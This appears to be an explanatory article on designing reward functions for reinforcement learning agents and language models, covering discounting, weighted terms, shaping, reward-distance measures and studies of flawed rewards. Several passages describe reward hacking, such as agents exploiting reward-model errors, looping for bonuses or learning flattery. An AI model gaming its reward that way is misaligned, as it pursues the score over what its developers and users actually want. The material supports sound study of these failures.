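# How the choice of reward shapes an AI agent's behaviour, and how behaviour can be adjusted after training

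## Rewards, policies and what a developer chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step or, for a language model, after each finished answer. A rule called the reward function determines its size. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

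The practitioner, a person or team, has to supply the reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this reward specification and notes that many researchers never do it, because they report results on standard benchmarks that already include a reward function. Anyone who builds an agent for a real application has to do it, and it is a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

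### The training loop

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the agent observes the state, the room temperature, and takes an action by turning the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is called its policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm then changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Over many attempts, the thermostat learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. In most current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it.

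One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The agent does not maximise the reward of the next step alone but the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.99^15, or about 0.86, and an agent that takes 17 steps has a return of about 0.84. Discounting therefore favours speed, even though the reward has no term for it.

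The effect depends heavily on the value of γ. Murphy works through a corridor of five squares with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, the agent has a reason to prefer one direction only in the square next to the goal. With γ = 1, a step away from the goal in the middle of the corridor is worth as much as a step towards it, because the agent can come back. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is best. One can also read γ as a horizon. For an agent that acts ten times a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

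### Rewards as weighted sums

A thermostat can make do with one criterion. Most tasks have several, and the usual hand-written reward adds them up:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wk·rk

Each r is a reward term, a measurable quantity such as speed or energy use. Each w is a reward weight, which sets how much its term counts.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break the writing of such a sum into steps, using a self-driving car as the example. The practitioner first lists what the car should do (avoid traffic, avoid tolls, drive smoothly) and asks why each item matters until only basic objectives remain: little time, little cost, few collisions, little discomfort. The practitioner then picks a measurable stand-in for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds, trip cost in dollars, peak acceleration or a passenger's satisfaction score. Since many of these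 measures overlap, the practitioner next chooses which to keep as reward terms, and finally sets the weights. Shi and Knox propose a formal procedure for all these steps, and note that even experts commonly proceed by trial and error.

The weights act as exchange rates. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and costs $6 in tolls, while another takes 30 minutes and is free. If the reward subtracts 1 point per minute and 1 point per dollar, the toll road scores −26 and the free road −30, so the agent learns to take the toll road. If the reward instead subtracts 2 points per dollar, the toll road scores −32 and the free road still scores −30, so the agent learns to take the free road, even though the car, the roads and the learning algorithm are the same. The two routes score equally when a dollar counts as much as 1 minute 40 seconds. Doubling both weights would not change the agent's choice,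 because only their ratio affects which route scores higher.

Some changes of weight matter less. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) trained simulated people to perform pointing-type tasks, with a reward made of a bonus for success, a term for distance to the target and a term for muscular effort. In a choice reaction task without the effort term, every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% accuracy, though larger ones slowed training, and varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. But when the effort term was included and its weight was too large, the agent failed the task. This is what one would expect, because the bonus and distance terms both favour reaching the target, so their proportions hardly matter, whereas the effort term works against them.

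A known weakness of adding reward terms together is that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that rewards for models that write code are often fixed weighted sums. PPO-Coder, for example, adds a score for whether the program runs correctly to two scores for its structure. With some weights, a program that looks right but fails can outscore one that works. The survey recommends counting the structural scores only when the program runs correctly.

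### Rewards for language models

Nobody has managed to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore learn part of the reward from judgements. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with their choices. The standard version assumes that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

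P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference and a lead of two points means 88%. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, the developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the reinforcement learning that followed, Lambert reports.

The loop is then a shortened form of the thermostat's. The model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One prompt with one answer usually makes up the entire episode, so developers normally set γ to 1. (Agents that use tools over many steps are closer to the original loop.)

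Developers seldom use a reward model alone. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result by comparing it with a known answer or running tests. Another language model can also judge the answer. OpenAI trains with signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the set of signals, and "their relative weighting, shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". The developer faces the same problem as with the car, but these qualities are harder to measure.

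One further ingredient has no counterpart in the car. A language model starts reinforcement learning already able to write, and the developers want to keep that ability. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this stage of training starts:

objective = reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the software uses the model's answers to estimate the divergence. Suppose the reference model gives an answer a probability of 1% and the model in training gives it 10%. The natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the deduction is about 0.23 points.

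Developers add the penalty because the reward model makes mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises only the learned score may exploit those mistakes, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the policy is then likely to collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers. Lambert's examples include long, confident but unhelpful answers and repeated rare word fragments that happen to raise the score. In 2026, most developers who trained on human preferences used some form of this penalty.

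The optimal policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy chooses that one over the other 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.2. β therefore acts like another reward weight. The overall scale of the reward made no difference to the car, but it matters here because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

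### What the practitioner decides

Before training starts, then, somebody has to settle at least the following.

1. Which terms go into the reward. Anything the practitioner leaves out counts for nothing, unless it happens to go along with something that is in.
2. How much each term weighs, including β for a language model.
3. The discount factor. Given a choice between 1 point in five steps and 2 points in twenty, an agent with γ = 0.99 does better to wait, while at γ = 0.9 it does better to take the nearer point.
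4. When an episode ends. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, the agent earns 1 point per step and the episode stops once the pole tips more than 12 degrees. Staying upright is the way to keep earning. Had the practitioner instead charged 1 point per step, which is a perfectly good way to teach an agent the shortest route to a goal, the best policy would be to drop the pole at once.
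5. Whose judgements train the reward model, and on what instructions.

The fifth decision is the hardest to inspect from outside. Lambert describes preference collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. The annotators are often contractors in a controlled setting, and the method relies on their choices matching what later users want. OpenAI warns on its alignment blog that reward models can also pick up quirks of the labelling, such as a preference for flattery or surface style. An AI judge that applies written criteria is easier to understand and correct, but its developers check it against far fewer human preferences.

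### From the task metric to the trained policy

Discussions of reward often run together four things that can come apart. The thermostat is enough to separate them.

The task metric is the practitioner's measure of success. For a heating system, it might be a comfortable room and a low fuel bill. The reward is what the agent receives in training, such as 1 point for any temperature between 68 and 72°F. An optimal policy is one that collects the highest return, and this reward has many. The agent could hold the room at 71.9°F all winter or switch the heater on and off every few seconds, provided the temperature stays between 68 and 72°F. Because the reward doesn't include fuel use, a policy that wastes fuel can earn the same return as one that saves it. The policy that training produces may not be optimal. For example, the agent might learn to heat whenever the room is below 70°F, but if the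 radiator stays hot for a while after the heater goes off, the room may rise above 72°F.

These gaps need different fixes. If the return is high but the fuel bill is too, more training will not help, because the reward does not match the metric. If the return itself is low, the reward may be fine and the learning may have failed. Murphy gives two common reasons for this. Some algorithms settle on a policy that no small change improves, though a better one exists. And where nearly every action earns 0, the agent may hardly ever come across a reward to learn from. In language models, a mismatch between metric and reward typically appears as a reward model score that keeps rising through training while the quality of the answers, judged separately, peaks and then falls.

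A proxy reward is used in place of the task metric because it is easier to write or to learn from. Shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want, as when a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Practitioners usually make all of these choices before training and then train a single policy. The agent receives only the sum, though some methods give it the weights as an input. The car from the earlier example learns one rate of exchange between minutes and dollars before it goes on the road, so a passenger in a hurry and a passenger short of money get the same route, and neither can adjust the trade-off. How much of an agent's behaviour does that early choice determine, how well do practitioners make it, and how much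 of it can they postpone until after training?

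## When two reward functions produce the same behaviour and when they do not

Doubling both weights in the self-driving car's reward did not change the route it chose, but doubling only the weight on tolls did. Researchers have worked out more generally which changes to a reward function can alter the optimal policy.

### Changes that make no difference

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. (The exception, as before, is a language model trained with a penalty weighted by β.)

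Adding a constant to every reward is riskier. If the task never ends, or if all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount. Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this isn't guaranteed when episode lengths vary, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. The change from +1 to −1 per step in CartPole added −2 to every reward, which made it best to drop the pole.

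Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a more useful kind of harmless addition:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and Φ (phi), the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. A practitioner who wants to speed up learning can give higher potentials to states nearer the goal. The agent then gets extra reward for moving toward the goal and loses reward for moving away. This is called potential-based shaping.

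To see why it is harmless, add up the extra rewards over an episode, discounting each one as usual:

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + γ²(γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)) + …

The first step adds γΦ(s_1) and the second step takes it away again. The second step adds γ²Φ(s_2), which the third takes away, and so on. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent does not control its starting state, so Φ(s_0) is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, γ^T approaches zero as T grows, and if it does end, the practitioner can set the potential of the end states to zero. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

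An ordinary bonus doesn't cancel like this. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle in a row of four positions, with a goal after the last one. Each move costs 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns 97 points. If the practitioner adds 3 points for every move forward along the row, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still costs 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point each time. The direct ride now earns 106, but the agent can earn more by shuttling back and forth long enough.

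Giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 repairs the reward. A move back now loses the 3 points that a move forward gained, and going forward and back costs 2 points, as it did originally. If the goal also has a potential of 9, the direct ride earns 106 and a ride with one detour earns 104, in both cases exactly 9 more than without shaping. (With no discounting and only one goal, its potential need not be zero.)

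Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, made this mistake in 1998. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition to the reward is safe in every environment, though a particular addition may still be harmless in some environments. In one of Knox's examples, an agent in a grid loses 1 point for every step that does not bring it closer to the goal. It learns the shortest path, but the reward will be wrong if someone moves the goal or if the practitioner misjudged which steps lead to it.

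Shaping can make learning much easier even though the best policy stays the same. The ideal potential for a state is the best return obtainable from it. With that potential, the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Nobody knows this return in advance, but a rough estimate can help. In a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time and each step gave a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues estimated it as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora later proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is.

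### Agreement on the best policy only

Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is available, the agent does what the user wants. If A becomes unreachable after training, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

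A stricter test is whether two rewards rank all policies in the same order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition for a given environment and discount factor. The rewards must differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, replacing rewards of 10 for one and 0 for the other with 5 for both does not change the ranking.

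### A courier with three routes

Most changes a practitioner makes to reward weights are not of these harmless kinds, but many of them still have no effect. Suppose a courier robot can take three routes, which score as follows for speed and care: fast (10, 2), middle (7, 7) and careful (2, 10). If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the values of the routes are

fast: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

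middle: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

careful: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

The careful route is best until w reaches 0.375, where 10 − 8w equals 7. The middle route is best from there until w reaches 0.625, where 2 + 8w equals 7, and the fast route is best above that.

| w | Fast | Middle | Careful | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.40 | 7.00 | 7.60 | Careful |
| 0.40 | 5.20 | 7.00 | 6.80 | Middle |
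| 0.60 | 6.80 | 7.00 | 5.20 | Middle |
| 0.62 | 6.96 | 7.00 | 5.04 | Middle |
| 0.63 | 7.04 | 7.00 | 4.96 | Fast |

Raising w from 0.40 to 0.60 does not change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 0.62 to 0.63 makes the robot take a different route, with 3 more points for speed and 5 fewer for care. The value of the best route rises only from 7 to 7.04, so a practitioner who watches only the return could miss the change.

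When an agent chooses from a limited number of options, gradually changing the reward generally leaves the optimal behaviour the same until the change crosses a threshold, where the behaviour switches abruptly. A practitioner can adjust a weight several times, see no effect and conclude that it doesn't matter, then find that the next small adjustment makes the agent behave very differently.

The robot will never choose some compromises, whatever the weights. If the middle route scored (5.5, 5.5), neither of the other routes would beat it on both counts, and some customers might well like it best. But the robot would never take it, because its value would be 5.5 at any weight, while the better of the other two always has a value of at least 6.

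Behaviour can also change smoothly if the options are continuous. Suppose the robot can drive at any speed v, and the reward is w·v minus a risk penalty of v²/20. The best speed is 10w, and moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 raises it from 6.2 to 6.3.

### Jumps in theory and in language models

Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if every state has a single best action, and this stays true for all nearby rewards, a small enough change in the reward produces only a small change in the policy. If two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the agent switch from one to the other. For example, an agent that chooses evenly among ten tied actions can shift 90% of its probability onto one of them after such a change. The proofs assume a discount factor below 1, rewards and transitions that vary continuously, compact sets of states and actions (roughly, bounded and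 without missing edges), and an agent that follows an exactly optimal policy.

The best obtainable return is much more stable. It changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the reward, or 100 times when γ = 0.99.

A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary and writes answers of limited length, so it meets the continuity conditions automatically. Xu argues that ties are common in language models because many wordings can be equally good. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, it gives the model no reason to choose a short answer over a long one, or sound reasoning over a justification made up afterwards. A small bonus for the right format or a small penalty for length breaks the tie and may abruptly change the style of the answers, an effect developers can use deliberately.

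Xu offers the theory as an explanation for sudden changes in real models, including flattery and ignored instructions, but this goes further than the theorems. They show that some tiny change in the reward would flip the policy at a tie, not that a typical change would. For models trained with several rewards, Xu also has to assume that the model behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the prompt but stay fixed when the rewards change.

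Common training methods also soften the jumps. Xu proves that with entropy regularisation, an extra reward for keeping choices random, the change in the policy is at most a constant multiple of the change in the reward. Entropy regularisation also makes the policy more random and loses some reward. The penalty for leaving the reference model has a similar effect, which we can see by applying the formula for the optimal policy from the previous section to the courier. Suppose there are only the fast and middle routes, and the reference policy chooses them equally often. With β = 1, moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 raises the probability of the fast route from 49% to 51%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.01, the same move raises it from 2% to 98%, so the change is still continuous but very steep.

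### The discount factor

Changing only the discount factor γ can change the best policy, as in the earlier choice between 1 point soon and 2 points later, and a small change can be enough. Suppose the courier gains 1 point by rushing over a kerb, but this leads to a repair that loses 2 points 50 steps later. Rushing is better if 2γ^50 is less than 1, which is true for any γ below about 0.986. At γ = 0.98 the repair counts as a loss of 0.73 points, so the best policy is to rush. At γ = 0.99 it counts as a loss of 1.21 points, so the best policy is to slow down. Both values look like reasonable settings, and a practitioner might choose between them to keep training stable without realising that the choice determines whether the courier should rush.

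The guarantee for shaping also depends on γ, which is why Gleave and colleagues define equivalent rewards for a fixed discount factor. Suppose a practitioner writes the shaping reward with γ = 0.99 and later trains the agent with γ = 0.9. The extra reward is then

0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.09Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets cancels as before. The remaining 0.09Φ(s′) is an ordinary bonus for every step spent in a high-potential state, so the agent may learn to linger near the goal.

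### When a different reward works better

So far we have assumed that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, so they may do better on the task metric with a reward that differs from that metric.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given learner to the highest average score on the metric across the environments it may face. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The metric, called fitness, was the number of steps on which the animal was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

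Many of these beat every reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0.5 or 1 for not being hungry. Thirst therefore lowered the reward by 0.04 while the animal was hungry. The size of this penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal did not eat enough.

Even rewards with the same best policy gave different results. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Rewards based on hunger alone did better when the researchers could choose both numbers freely, including negative ones. Changing the numbers this way only rescales the reward and adds a constant, which left the best policy the same because the animal's life had no episodes that it could cut short or prolong. Singh and colleagues suspect that exploration explains the difference.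 The animal's estimates of each action's value started close to zero, so small negative rewards made the actions it had already tried look worse than the untried ones.

In a second experiment, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave the animal a small reward for opening boxes even when they were empty, so it already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

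Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the advantage comes from the learner's limits. Their simulated bird searched three corridors for worms and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Besides the reward for eating, it could receive a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped a lot, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. When the bird planned eight steps ahead, enough to find a worm from anywhere, the bonus no longer helped.

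The difference was larger when the bird could see a worm only on reaching it. With the designer's reward, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, far fewer than the 6,000 a bird moving at random would find. With a reward made up mostly of the bonus, it ate about 74,500. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate 115,300.

The experiments used small simulated worlds, and the researchers found the good rewards by trying many candidates on the same learner that would use them. The experiments still show that copying the task metric into the reward is not always best. How the reward should differ from the metric depends on what the learner cannot do, so a reward that suits one agent may be wrong for a more capable one.

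### Measuring the distance between two rewards

It would be useful to measure how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on each, but comparing their values directly does not work. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward by a hundred changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies, and that a tiny reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders even though their values are almost the same.

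Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes the effect of shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If somebody raises the potential of state s, then R(s, a, s′) falls, but the average of −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so C stays the same. EPIC then takes a sample of possible steps, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ (rho) between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

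D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

The measure can reveal differences that would not show up in training. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid in which one row was a cliff. Both had the same best policy if every move succeeded, but the distance between them was 0.27. If the agent sometimes slipped, accepting a small penalty to walk further from the edge was worthwhile under one reward but not the other.

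The measured distance between two rewards depends on which steps are in the sample. In a maze, the researchers tested a reward called Mirage, which they had designed to produce misleadingly small distances. It matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. On random steps, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, while a reward learned from preferences was 0.069 from it. But agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4 under the true reward, against −5.6 for the learned one. When the sample mixed random steps with an expert's, Mirage's distance rose to 0.397. EPIC also averages over pairs of states that may never follow one another, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate on such unfamiliar inputs.

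Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

loss ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the sample under-represents the steps that the best policies take. This guarantee is loose, since K can be as high as 324 even in a 3 × 3 grid with four actions and uniform coverage. It also applies only to optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later argued that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case loss over policies in general. Their own family of measures, STARC, gives both but requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

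The courier example shows how little the EPIC distance reveals about behaviour. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision and give the three routes equal coverage, moving w from 0.40 to 0.60 gives a distance of 0.81 but doesn't change the robot's route. Moving w from 0.62 to 0.63 does change the route, although the distance is only 0.017. This small distance correctly indicates that only 0.04 points of reward are at stake, but a customer with a fragile parcel would notice the 5-point difference in care.

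EPIC also does not measure how hard a reward is to learn from. The EPIC distance between a reward given only at the goal and a shaped version that guides the agent there is zero, but an agent with limited training time may reach the goal only when trained on the shaped version.

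## How practitioners write reward functions and where they go wrong

Nobody can look up the best reward for a given learner, and few teams can try thousands of candidates, so most practitioners write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change the reward and start again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts, 22 of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole and rewritten the reward to close it. Thirteen had rewritten the reward because the agent had stopped improving.

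Closing a loophole in a reward brings it closer to the task, but rewriting a reward because the agent has stopped improving may only tailor it to the algorithm in use at the time.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

To find out how common this is, Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry Thirsty, the small world of food and water in which Singh and colleagues searched for optimal rewards. The task metric is again the number of steps without hunger, and a thirsty agent still cannot eat. The agent lives for 200 steps in a grid with a few walls, and eating prevents hunger for one step. On each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

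A reward in this world is four numbers, one for each state, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither]. The task metric is the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

The researchers took 5,196 such rewards, trained ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order is reversed.

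| Setting changed | Tau between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that the same reward in a pair is better under both settings about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents avoided hunger on about 24% of their training steps at γ = 0.8 but only about 3% at γ = 0.99, averaged over 1,000 further runs.

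Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. A reward is overfit if it beats another reward with the learner it was tuned on but loses to it across a wider range of learners. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The researchers ranked 107 rewards under each of four algorithms, and the correlations between the rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents spent 232,055 of a million training steps without hunger under the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 steps under A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

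Some of the disagreement across discount factors is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. That can't explain the result for the learning rate, which affects only how the agent learns. But averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero, so the true correlations are probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

Overfitting also makes research results harder to trust. If a team tunes a reward while working on its own algorithm and then tests a rival algorithm on the same reward, the comparison favours the team's algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that anyone may tune as a setting of the learning algorithm.

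### Thirty experts and four numbers

The same researchers then watched 30 people design a reward for this world. Each person had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed. Participants received $40 each, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

Afterwards the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so the learning algorithm could not have caused a bad result. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to a policy as good as the best policy for the task metric. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did, so the other 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so a reward could do well in every trial and still fail to encode the task.

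Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should get 1, and that being both was worst and should get −1. P25 also thought that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, so being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This is a reasonably sensible ranking of the individual states, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever.

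We can check this with arithmetic, ignoring discounting. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water, the longest distance in P25's 4 × 4 grid. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry. It goes about ten steps without thirst, then spends one step thirsty before the next drink takes effect. In 11 steps it earns 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 points, or 0.18 per step.

Now suppose the agent goes to eat, and is lucky enough to reach the food before it gets thirsty.

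| Stage of the trip | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | +2.70 |
| Eat until thirsty: nine meals at 1.0, the last at −0.35 | 10 | +8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.00 |
| Drink | 1 | +0.30 |
| Total | 29 | +2.65 |

That comes to 0.09 points per step, half of what the agent earns by drinking. The chance of reaching the food without getting thirsty is only 0.9^9, or about 39%. If the agent gets thirsty on the way, it has to turn back at −1 per step.

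P25 probably meant the 0.3 as a small reward for being halfway to the goal. But the agent can collect it on almost every step, whereas it can collect the 1.0 only in short runs, each followed by a long walk that lowers its total reward. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated states by how good they seemed, as P25 did, and that only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. They consider this way of rating states the main reason for the invalid rewards.

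Noticing the problem did not always prevent it. P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", yet submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for that state. The reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones. Booth and colleagues take such cases as support for methods that treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted rather than as an exact statement of it.

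Overfitting occurred here too. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20 dropped a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031. The test is rather strict, because it counts a reward as overfit if any earlier attempt did clearly better under any of the three algorithms, including ones the participant never used.

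It is unclear how far these results carry over to professional work. The study used a single toy world, 29 of the 30 participants were students (seven of them undergraduates), and passing one course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to count as an expert. An engineer with several weeks would surely notice an agent that never eats. But most real tasks are much harder. The participants had only four numbers to choose and knew the task metric from the start. They could have entered [0, 0, 1, 1], which every available algorithm could learn from, but 97% added shaping anyway.

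### Errors in published driving rewards

Similar mistakes appear in the work of experienced researchers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten closely, usually writing to the papers' authors for details, and drew up eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward.

| Check | Result |
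|---|---|
| Does the reward contain shaping that might change the best policy? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Do people and the reward rank two drives in opposite orders? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| How many crashes does the reward tolerate? | All 9 tolerated more than a drunk teenage driver causes |
| Have agents learned to exploit a loophole? | No disastrous cases |
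| Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | No count; passenger comfort is one example |
| Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repair costs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 papers |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a flaw and failing any of the others as a warning. In the journal version, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) also count a missing outcome as a flaw.

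For the second check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but a reward can favour the crash. In an invented example, a car earns 1 point per 100 metres and loses 20 for a collision. A 10-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway then earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while the parked car earns nothing. The mistake is to size the penalty against the single point for 100 metres instead of the 50 points the car collects before it crashes. P25 made the same kind of mistake.

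The third check asks at what crash rate driving becomes no better than staying at home. If p is the share of trips that succeed, that point is where

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

and G is the return. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Then p is 5/6, so driving remains worthwhile as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

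Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards with enough information and compared the results with US accident statistics. Even the strictest reward made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which it would be unfair to judge by the standards of real roads.)

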